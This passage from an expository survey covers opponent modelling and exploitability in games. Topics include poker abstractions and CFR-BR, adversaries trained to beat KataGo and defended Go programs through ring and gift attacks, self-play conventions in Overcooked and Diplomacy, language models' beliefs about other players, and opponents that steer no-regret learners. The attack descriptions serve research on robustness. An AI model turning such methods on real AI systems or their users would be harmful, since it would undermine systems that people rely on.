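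A data biased response corrects for missing and scarce data, but its confidence in the model depends only on the number of observations. That confidence would be just as high if the observations came from an old version of the opponent, or if the model grouped together situations that the opponent treats differently.

Researchers still build on these methods. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, accept a deviation from equilibrium as real only when a statistical test supports it, and calculate the exploitability of the finished strategy before the agent uses it. In Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough for this calculation, a *p* of 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain against one opponent with 6% of its exploitability. With the same model and the same *p*, their method had an exploitability of 0.15, compared with 2.04 for a weighted coin toss between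 the best response and the equilibrium strategy.

### Equilibria of a simplified game

An agent that plays an equilibrium strategy doesn't need a model of its opponent, but it has to solve the game. Limit hold'em has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, far too many for the methods of the 2000s, so researchers solved an abstraction, a smaller game that treats similar situations as identical. For the CFR5 experiments, Johanson and colleagues sorted hands into five groups by strength in each betting round, which reduced the game to about 6.45 billion states.

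An abstraction brings back an implicit opponent model. If both players use it, the opponent in the solved game cannot tell apart two hands in the same group, or never bets an amount that the abstraction leaves out. The equilibrium strategy is safe only against opponents with these limits.

Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, give a small example of how much can go wrong. These are the agent's payoffs in one version of it:

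| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays middle | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays up | 2 | 0 | −10 |
| Agent plays down | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the agent's abstraction leaves out the opponent's action "right". In the equilibrium of this smaller game, the agent plays up one third of the time and has an expected payoff of 2/3 whichever remaining action the opponent plays. In the full game, the opponent plays right and the agent loses 4 on average. If it had always played down, it would have lost only 1, which is the best it can guarantee. The agent's equilibrium strategy from the smaller game therefore has an exploitability of zero in that game and 3 in the full game.

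Until 2011, nobody had measured this difference for a serious limit hold'em program. Visiting every state of the game would have taken ten years at three billion states a second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues found shortcuts that reduced the work to 76 days of processor time, or about a day on 72 processors. They applied the method to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program | Exploitability |
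|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | −3 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Hyperborean, GGValuta and PULPO all came within 9 of Rockhopper in direct play, but the exploitability of these four programs ranged from 135 to 399. PULPO's designers gave up some safety to win more from weak opponents, and it won the event that rewarded total winnings, but even without PULPO the range is 135 to 300. So the winner of a match between two programs may be the one that would lose far more to a well-prepared opponent.

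These figures are worst cases. Johanson and colleagues point out in the 2011 work that an opponent who did not know a program's whole strategy beforehand would be unlikely to win as much.

### Overfitting to the simplified game

Researchers usually solved an abstraction with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Two strategies play each other over many iterations, and each shifts towards the actions that would have scored better. Their averages over the iterations approach an equilibrium of the abstract game. This lowers exploitability in the abstract game, which is a proxy for the goal of lowering it in real poker.

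Johanson, Waugh and colleagues tracked the program's exploitability in the real game and in the abstract game as CFR ran. Both fell quickly at first. Then exploitability in the real game began to rise slowly and steadily, while exploitability in the abstract game kept falling as the program got closer to a perfect solution of that game.

A year later, *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) presented a remedy called CFR-BR. The program still uses an abstraction that makes it treat similar hands alike, but it trains against an opponent that distinguishes every hand and plays a best response for most of the hand. Training therefore directly reduces the program's exploitability in the real game.

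The main obstacle was memory. Storing a complete strategy for the unrestricted opponent would have taken 140 terabytes. CFR-BR computes the opponent's best response for one small part of the game at a time and then discards it, which cut the memory needed for the opponent to about one gigabyte.

| Abstraction | Lowest exploitability during CFR | Exploitability at the end of CFR | Exploitability with CFR-BR |
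|---|---|---|---|
| 57 million decision points, 10 groups of hands | 277 | 305 | 93 |
| 57 million decision points, 9,000 groups of hands | 241 | 289 | 61 |
| 5.8 billion decision points | not reported | 104 | 41 |

The first row shows that stopping CFR at the best moment would have lowered exploitability by 28, from 305 to 277. Changing the training opponent lowered it by 212. Early stopping prevents similar losses from training too long in some single-agent problems, but most of the exploitability here came from training against an opponent with the same blind spots.

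CFR-BR also produced surprisingly good strategies from very crude abstractions. One abstraction sorted hands into two groups in each round, and the resulting strategy was small enough to fit on a floppy disk. Its exploitability was 218, lower than that of five of the seven programs that Johanson, Waugh and colleagues had measured from the 2010 competition.

The safer CFR-BR strategies did worse in ordinary matches, losing by roughly 17 to 26 a hand to CFR strategies that used the same abstraction. Against a stronger program with an abstraction a hundred times larger, they also lost by more than those CFR strategies did. A CFR strategy is well suited to opponents who simplify poker in a similar way, as most competition programs did. A designer who wants to win such a competition therefore has little reason to prefer CFR-BR, even though it gives much better protection against an opponent who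 does not share the simplification.

### Other attempts to reduce overfitting

Ganzfried and colleagues suspected that the exact probabilities in an equilibrium of an abstract game are artifacts of the abstraction. They tried deleting every action with a probability below a threshold and, at the extreme, kept only the most likely action. Deleting actions below 15% reduced the exploitability of GS6 from 464 to 318. But the same threshold raised Hyperborean's exploitability from 235 to 259, and keeping only the most likely action raised it to 437.

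Ganzfried and colleagues suggest that rounding helps when the abstraction is coarse and hurts when it is fine. Without enough rounding, the strategy stays fitted to the abstraction, but too much rounding lets opponents infer its cards from its actions. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, because there were only two programs to compare. Rounding helped against real competitors. Their no-limit program that kept only the most likely action won the total-winnings event in 2010, and it beat a version of itself with the 15% threshold by 80 a hand.

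Solving a game with slightly wrong payoffs could also help. In one abstraction, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues found that a strategy computed with the correct payoffs had an exploitability of 267 in the real game. Exploitability fell to 261 when they gave the winner of each hand an extra 4% during the calculation. They had no firm explanation, but thought the change might mask some of the abstraction's errors.

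Using a larger abstraction was the most reliable way to make strategies less exploitable. Waugh and others had found cases in toy poker games where a more detailed abstraction gave a much more exploitable strategy, but Johanson, Waugh and colleagues saw no sign that such cases were common in limit hold'em. Exploitability fell as the abstraction grew for all four methods they compared. It also fell consistently across the University of Alberta's competition programs from 2007 to 2010, as researchers there solved larger games with better methods. The gains became smaller as abstractions grew, but the trend was predictable.

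Overfitting didn't stop progress in limit hold'em. In 2015 a program called Cepheus essentially solved the full game, using more than 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage. The exploitability figures from 2010 to 2012 are now out of date for that game, but overfitting remains a problem in any game too large to solve without simplifying it.

### No-limit hold'em

No-limit hold'em is such a game. The competition version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁴ in limit hold'em, because players can choose from thousands of bet sizes. Nobody can compute an exact best response in a game this large, so Lisý and Bowling (2016) designed a simpler test, local best response, in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*.

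The test is given the program's strategy but not its cards. After each of the program's actions, it calculates how likely the program is to hold each of the 1,326 possible pairs of cards. It then chooses the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that nobody will bet again. This assumption is crude, and a perfect opponent would win at least as much, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability.

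Lisý and Bowling tested four abstraction-based programs, including the second- and third-placed entries in the 2016 competition. In the test, the programs lost about 3,300 to 5,100 a hand. Even allowing for chance, each was exploitable for more than 3,180, over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. The competition's top three programs had finished within 24 of each other.

The grouping of cards caused most of the losses. The 2014 version of Hyperborean lost about 4,800 a hand even when the test used only bet sizes in the program's abstraction. A fifth program treated every hand separately but considered only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all of a player's chips. It could lose at most 90 to an opponent limited to those two sizes, but it lost 2,403 when the test could use others.

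The fifth program also shows how loose the lower bound can be. When limited to the program's own bet sizes, the test lost 536 a hand, although a true best response would have won 90. A high result in this test is strong evidence that a program is exploitable, but a low result is little evidence that it is safe.

### The strongest programs in 2025 and 2026

GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program, is arguably the strongest player of no-limit hold'em. It learned through self-play over hundreds of millions of hands, and it computes its strategy during play, whereas older programs looked theirs up in the solution to a fixed abstraction of the game. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic et al., 2026) reports that in 2022 it beat Slumbot, the 2018 competition champion, by 194 a hand over 150,000 hands. *PokerSkill* (2026), a separate project on language models that play poker, also treats it as the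 state of the art.

Provost and colleagues, who work for the company that makes GTO Wizard AI, describe the program's exploitability as close to zero but give no measurement. Its exploitability can't be inferred from its win over Slumbot. Local best response had won about 4,000 a hand from the 2016 version of Slumbot, many times more than GTO Wizard AI won from the later champion. A large win over another program can therefore be far smaller than that program's exploitability, and it is even weaker evidence of the winner's own. Computing a strategy during play removes a known cause of the earlier failures, so a large improvement is likely, but its size is unknown.

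Solly is a recent agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that neural networks trained to beat Solly in a small three-player version of the game won about 0.25 units a round from the more advanced versions of the agent. This is a lower bound on how much an opponent could win, because a better-trained one might win more.

Language models are much weaker at poker. Provost and colleagues had each of 14 models play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.3, at a very high reasoning setting, did best, losing 160 a hand. GPT-4 lost 1,362 a hand, so newer models improved a great deal in less than three years. GPT-5.3 still misread the suits of its cards in about 2% of hands.

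Provost and colleagues think the models are probably much more exploitable than these losses suggest. The models vary their play too little, so their bets reveal what they hold. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it raised again only with the very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold. GTO Wizard AI does not exploit these habits because it does not adapt to the player it faces.

A score against a near-equilibrium program therefore won't reveal mistakes that the program doesn't exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper ties on average with choosing each move equally often at random. Likewise, a poker program could improve until it tied with GTO Wizard AI but still lose heavily to an opponent who studied how it plays.

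## Assuming that others play as oneself does

GTO Wizard AI and many other strong game programs learned through self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Nobody has to specify an opponent model, because the agent itself serves as one. The agent earns reward for whatever works against players like itself, so its strategy comes to fit opponents with its own habits and blind spots.

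Some programs also use this model explicitly while they play. KataGo, a leading program for the board game Go, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations, which requires predicting the opponent's replies. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains that programs of this type take those predictions from their own network. This is reasonable in training, where the opponent is a copy of the program, but it is an assumption that any other opponent would play the same way.

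### When self-play is enough

In a two-player zero-sum game, the assumption does no harm if self-play reaches an equilibrium, because an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game against any opponent. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, compare two small games to show why the zero-sum condition matters. In the competitive game, an agent that expects perfect play chooses a move that guarantees it 3, and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent expects its partner to help reach an outcome worth 8 to both, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst possible result.

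Self-play also has to converge. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of all play so far provably approaches an equilibrium under idealised forms of self-play such as fictitious play, but the latest version of the agent may be no better than the first. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by training only against its previous version. If the first version always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor in every round, yet every version has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible.

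Winning matches is therefore weak evidence of convergence. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an agent for 100,000 games of Leduc hold'em with a standard reinforcement learning method that does not guarantee an equilibrium. A perfect opponent could win an average of 2.39 a hand from the agent, slightly more than the 2.37 it could win from a random player. A near-equilibrium strategy won only 0.72 a hand from the same agent.

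Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, so training can reach only a tiny fraction of them. Two copies of a program tend to avoid the same positions, and if both misjudge a position in the same way, neither learns to exploit the other's mistake. The result resembles a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the program's estimates fit the games it plays but may be wrong about other games. There were still reasons to expect strong Go programs to be safe. Self-play should find the weaknesses that are easy to exploit, and some researchers had argued that cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors become rarer as players of real games improve.

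### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. They try to control territory and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Wang and colleagues trained programs, which they call adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. An adversary could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to its weights, and KataGo did not learn during the attack.

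Wang and colleagues trained the adversary much as KataGo was trained, with two main changes. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict replies. This replaced self-play's assumption that the opponent plays as oneself does with a much more accurate model of the opponent. Since a beginner would lose every game to KataGo, the adversary first played early versions, then later ones, and then versions that searched more.

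The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass too early. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its final move, but it won only 1.2% of them. A simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

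Timbers and colleagues had found a similar weakness in their own program. Both exploits relied on computer scoring rules that count stray stones a human player would remove as dead. We can therefore infer little from these wins about the programs' skill at ordinary Go.

The second attack is harder to dismiss. The adversary leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table gives the adversary's results by KataGo's number of visits, a measure of how much it searches before each move.

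| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defence. This attack used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, which was more than the first attack used.

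The adversary plays Go badly. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server and ranked at about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. In those games the adversary made the same kind of error as KataGo, because it predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a correct model of its human opponents would have helped it much.

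Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The strategy worked much better when a human used it. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs. The general plan seems to carry over well between programs, while the adversary's exact moves seem to depend more on KataGo's particular weaknesses.

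### Attacks on defended programs

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who began some of the program's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. For the second, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a Go program whose neural network was a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, and its developer had suggested that this might prevent it from judging large rings correctly.

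All three defended programs lost to newly trained attackers.

| Defence | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
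| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would need to recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. It makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

The defences made attacks less reliable or increased the computation they needed. The separately trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defended program used 4,096 visits. A fixed attack was easy to stop, and the original ring adversary never beat the December 2023 version. But attackers could adapt with little computation. The gift attack needed 6% as much computation as its victim's training, and the separately trained attacker needed less than 5%. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18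 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because very different networks trained in this way share it. The evidence is indirect, because they did not train a program of similar strength without self-play, though the vision transformer makes one alternative explanation unlikely. Self-play may explain why the program had not learned about rings in the first place, but the nine-round defence suggests that a lack of varied opponents is only part of the problem, since the program learned so little from seeing many rings. In each round, 18% of its training games were against an attacker, and it learned to beat that attacker more than 95% of the time. It then lost to rings that differed in ways a human player would barely notice.

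*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports results that fit the same pattern in another game, the digital card game Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against a learner trained to beat them. The exact difference is uncertain because there was only one training run for each defence.

### Partners with other conventions

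Self-play in a zero-sum game rewards each copy for finding the other's weaknesses. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that cooperative games lack this incentive. Once two copies have found a way to work together, neither gains by changing its behaviour alone. In one of their test games, two agents must reach different squares. One pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, and another pair the reverse. If training produces each convention equally often, the agents in half of all new pairings will head for the same square, even though every agent does perfectly with the partner it trained with.

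Carroll and colleagues tested whether this happens with people. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for a shared reward of 20. One agent trained by self-play, and a second trained within a small population of similar agents. A third trained with a model of human play built from roughly eight games between people in each of five kitchens.

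Sixty people then each played with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model earned more than the other two in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01) after excluding 41 games in which the participants seemed to be testing the agent's limits rather than trying to cooperate. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06), although the advantage over population training remained.

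In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if traffic would move in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Participants learned to work around these habits, which may be why the differences were smaller than in simulations, where the partner was an imitation of a human player that could not adapt.

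These failures have two possible causes. The agent may follow a convention its partner does not share, or the partner may lead it into situations it never met in training, where it plays badly with anyone. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis et al., 2025) separates the two with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights an odd- or even-numbered bulb depending on the animal. Bob could always guess the animal by checking whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so they need no convention. Yet a Bob trained by self-play fails with a new Alice who presses different buttons. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random guesses perfectly with every partner.

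Gessler and colleagues then trained ten agents by self-play in each Overcooked kitchen and paired each agent with copies of itself and with the other nine. They repeated this with games that started from a wider range of situations. The table shows the three kitchens where new partners caused a large loss.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with itself | Ordinary self-play: with others | Wider range of starts: with itself | Wider range of starts: with others |
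|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The wider range of starting positions closed 40% of the gap in Coordination Ring, 58% in Counter Circuit and 87% in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar situations, and they designed a new version that requires more coordination. They may somewhat overestimate how much unfamiliar situations matter, because the extra starting positions came from games between the same ten agents that later had to cooperate. The agents never trained together, but they did practise in situations that those partners produce.

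Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better if an agent had to learn many kitchens at once. Jha and colleagues tried this with a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. Their agents cooperated better with new partners than agents trained with a varied population in a single kitchen, and people who played with them rated them the most cooperative.

Training in varied kitchens does not remove an agent's conventions altogether. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested the same type of agent in a game where two players must meet at one of two locations. With new partners and new locations, it scored about half as much as an agent trained with both varied partners and varied locations. When 73 people played Overcooked with six types of agent, the one trained with both kinds of variety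 scored highest, and the participants rated it the most adaptable.

Even a varied set of training partners can leave out the kinds of people an agent will meet. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which onion soup is more efficient to make than tomato soup. Agents that learn by self-play all make onion soup, so a population of them includes no partner who prefers tomato soup. An agent trained with that population spoils the soup of a person who prefers tomato. The agent's implicit model of its partners is misspecified, and training with more partners of the same kind would not correct it.

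### Anchoring self-play to human behaviour in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who write down their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. Players compete for territory but need one another's support to gain it. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained agents by self-play without human games. Their agent for a two-player variant, which is zero-sum, was superhuman. In the full seven-player game, their agent's strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games. One would expect this if the full game has several equilibria and self-play finds one that people do not use.

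In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin and colleagues kept self-play but penalised strategies for moving away from human play. In its simplest form, the agent maximises

expected payoff − *λ* KL(*π* ‖ *h*),

where *π* is its strategy, *h* is a model of human play learned from past games, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The solution gives each action *a* a probability proportional to *h*(*a*) exp(*u*(*a*)/*λ*), where *u*(*a*) is the action's expected payoff. The agent therefore prefers actions that pay well, but needs a larger gain to justify an action that people rarely take.

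This can change the convention that self-play reaches. Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, and people choose left 90% of the time. Ordinary self-play could settle permanently on the right. With *λ* = 1, an agent whose copy always chooses right would itself choose right only 23% of the time, and repeated adjustment leads both copies to choose left about 96% of the time. With *λ* = 0.1, the penalty is too weak to move two copies away from the right if they start there.

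Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of their agent in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Both had a higher average score than every other participant who played more than two games. They ranked first and third on a rating of playing strength.

### Misjudging an opponent and playing badly

A low score can mean that an agent has a wrong model of its opponent or that it replies badly to the model it has. Let *t* be the opponent's real strategy, *b*\* the best response to it, *b* the best response to the agent's model, and *s* the strategy the agent actually plays. The agent's shortfall is then

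*u*(*b*\*, *t*) − *u*(*s*, *t*) = [*u*(*b*\*, *t*) − *u*(*b*, *t*)] + [*u*(*b*, *t*) − *u*(*s*, *t*)].

The first bracket is the loss from using the wrong model, and the second is the loss from replying badly to that model. The score gives only their sum, so one error can hide the other. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the agent expected extra rock, but the opponent played extra scissors. The agent's reply, paper, lost 0.1 a round, while rock would have earned 0.1. If the agent had played scissors by mistake, it would have earned 0, recovering half of the 0.2 a round lost through the wrong model.

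Researchers can measure the first bracket by giving the agent a better model and changing nothing else. Wang and colleagues did something close to this with their own adversary, whose search predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of those losses it had reached a winning position before making a mistake. When the researchers let it simulate KataGo's search as well, it found the correct move in all five positions, so these mistakes came from misjudging the opponent. Some of the positions needed only 10 simulated visits, while one needed 100,000.

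KataGo's own mistakes are closer to plain bad play. For ten games that it lost with 1,600 visits, a Go expert identified the last position from which KataGo could still have won with best play by both sides. Each position therefore had a winning move against any opponent. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a correct move in eight of the ten positions. It did so by evaluating the board better, without a better model of the adversary.

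Carroll and colleagues ran a similar test in Overcooked with agents that plan ahead. A planner that modelled its partner as optimal did poorly with a simulated human, partly because the simulated human moved much more slowly than the model predicted. A planner with an exact model of the simulated human did much better. But when the planner used a model learned from different human games, it and the simulated human often got stuck repeating the same actions, and the team could do much worse than with the exact model. The researchers had removed all randomness from the players to make planning feasible, which probably made such loops more common.

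### What language models assume about others

Language models can be systematically wrong about how people choose, even though they learn mainly from human text rather than self-play. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues asked models including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus to predict or simulate people's choices between gambles, and compared the answers with a large set of real choices. The models' answers were closer than the real choices to expected value theory, which says that people choose the option with the highest average payoff.

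A model that relies on expected value will predict that people prefer a 50% chance of 70, worth 35 on average, to a certain 30, although many would take the certain amount. Liu and colleagues found that models and people draw highly correlated inferences from other people's decisions. People also tend to assume that others are rational, so the models may have learned how people expect each other to behave rather than how they actually behave.

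This experiment measures the model of other people directly, since nobody's score depends on a reply. It gives less evidence of how much the error would hurt a player's results in a game. The language models it tested are also several generations old.

Guessing games are closer to strategic play. In the usual version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. Someone who expects the others to reason this way picks 22, and further steps lead towards 0, the equilibrium. In a well-known experiment of the 1990s, people chose about 37 on average, so the winning number would have been about 24. A player who assumed that everyone would reason all the way to equilibrium would have picked 0 and lost.

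Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had language models play versions of this game against groups of opponents described to them. The models adjusted their choices to the description, but most picked lower numbers than human players had in similar experiments, which suggests that they overestimated how far their opponents would reason. Low numbers alone do not prove a wrong belief, because a model might recognise the game and repeat the textbook answer. To tell these two explanations apart, a researcher would also have to ask the model what average it expects.

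In the two-player version, guesses of *x* and *y* give a target of (*x* + *y*)/3, which always lies below the midpoint between them. The lower number therefore wins, and 0 can never lose whatever the opponent does. None of the models consistently found this strategy, and no belief about the opponent can justify missing it.

In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 could predict its opponent but did not use the prediction. It played a game in which two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. Suppose a player gets 10 for matching on its own favourite, 7 for matching on the other's, and 0 for a mismatch. With a partner who alternates between the two, a player who alternates in step averages 8.5 a round, while one who always chooses its favourite averages 5. GPT-4 tended to insist on its favourite,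 but when the researchers asked it only to predict the partner's next move, it picked up the alternation after a few rounds.

Akata and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. It began to alternate and coordinated more successfully with human players. This suggests that, at least once the pattern had become clear, GPT-4 had an adequate model of its partner but replied poorly to the move it expected, so training it on more data about its partners would not have been the obvious remedy.

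The test of GPT-5.4 by Xie and colleagues suggests the opposite. Most of the model's errors in hide-and-seek disappeared when the researchers told it what its opponent believed, so those errors arose before it chose a reply. The experiments in *Epistemic Traps* did not include this comparison, so they left open several explanations of the models' behaviour.

The comparison is still imperfect, because a model given the opponent's beliefs no longer has to read the history correctly. Some of the errors that disappeared may have been misreadings, like GPT-5.3's mistakes about the suits of its cards in poker. A further test could give the model an accurate summary of the history but not the opponent's beliefs. If most of the errors remained, the model would be drawing the wrong conclusions about its opponent from evidence it had read correctly.

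## Opponents that shape what the learner believes

An agent's model of its opponent can also be wrong because the opponent knows how the agent learns and deliberately misleads it, as in the input spoofing that Manheim describes.

### Losing every round of matching pennies

Matching pennies is the hide-and-seek game from earlier, played with coins. The learner wins 1 from the opponent if both show the same side, and loses 1 if they differ. The learner could guarantee itself an average of 0 by tossing its coin. Suppose it instead uses fictitious play and shows whichever side the opponent has shown more often, or heads if the counts are equal. The opponent knows this rule, so it works out what the learner will show and shows the other side.

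| Round | Heads and tails counted so far | Learner shows | Opponent shows | Payoff the learner expects | Payoff it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | heads | tails | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | tails | heads | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | heads | tails | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | tails | heads | 0.33 | −1 |
| 101 | 50 and 50 | heads | tails | 0 | −1 |
| 102 | 50 and 51 | tails | heads | 0.01 | −1 |

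The observed frequencies approach 50–50, so the learner expects a payoff close to 0, but it loses 1 in every round. More data will not help, because the learner's model wrongly assumes that the opponent's frequencies are fixed. Esponda and Pouzo study misspecified models of this kind.

The learner needs to randomise to protect itself, because an opponent who knows its rule can predict any move that the rule determines from the history of play. This is true even if the learner has a better model. If the learner noticed that the opponent was alternating and replied to that, an opponent who knew the new rule could predict the new replies too.

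### What low regret guarantees

A common measure of a learner's performance is its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, given the moves the opponent actually made:

regret = max over *a* of Σ *u*(*a*, *oₜ*) − Σ *u*(*aₜ*, *oₜ*),

where *aₜ* and *oₜ* are the learner's and the opponent's moves in round *t*. After 100 rounds of the example, always showing heads would have won 50 rounds and lost 50, for a total of 0. The learner has −100, so its regret is 100. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does, so its average regret per round goes to zero. Fictitious play does not meet this standard.

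Multiplicative weights is one algorithm that does. It plays each action with a probability proportional to exp(*ηS*), where *S* is the total the action would have earned so far and *η* is a learning rate. Suppose *η* is 0.01 and the opponent alternates between tails and heads as before. When the totals are equal, the learner shows each side half the time and breaks even on average. After the opponent shows tails, tails is two points ahead, so the learner shows it with probability 50.5%. The opponent then shows heads, so the learner loses 0.01 on average and the totals are equal again. Over 10,000 rounds the learner loses about 50, whereas fictitious play would have lost 10,000.

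Low regret gives this kind of protection in every two-player zero-sum game. Whatever mixture of moves the opponent has used, some single action would have earned at least the game's value *v* per round against it. After *T* rounds, the learner has therefore earned at least *Tv* minus its regret.

An opponent may still win a smaller amount. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show that under certain conditions its total gain can grow with the square root of *T* against a widely used family of no-regret algorithms. A game four times as long doubles the total gain but halves the gain per round. Random errors in the learner's payoff estimates do not necessarily prevent this square-root gain, even though they might make the learner harder to predict.

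### Steering a learner in general-sum games

In a general-sum game, the learner's regret does not limit the opponent's gain in this way, because one player's gain need not be the other's loss. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, call the opponent the optimizer and compare its payoff with the Stackelberg value. The Stackelberg value is the most the optimizer could earn in a single round if it first committed to a strategy, possibly a randomized one, and the learner then best-responded. Under mild assumptions, the optimizer can earn roughly this much per round against any no-regret learner.

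The optimizer can earn more against some no-regret learners. An algorithm is mean-based if it rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is much lower than another's. Multiplicative weights and several other common algorithms are mean-based. The game below is adapted from one that Deng and colleagues use. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
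|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer plays bottom | −2, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. But suppose the optimizer plays top for 500 rounds and then bottom for 500. To keep the numbers simple, assume the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far.

| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Optimizer earns | Learner earns |
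|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | top | left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | bottom | left | −100 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | bottom | right | 900 | 0 |

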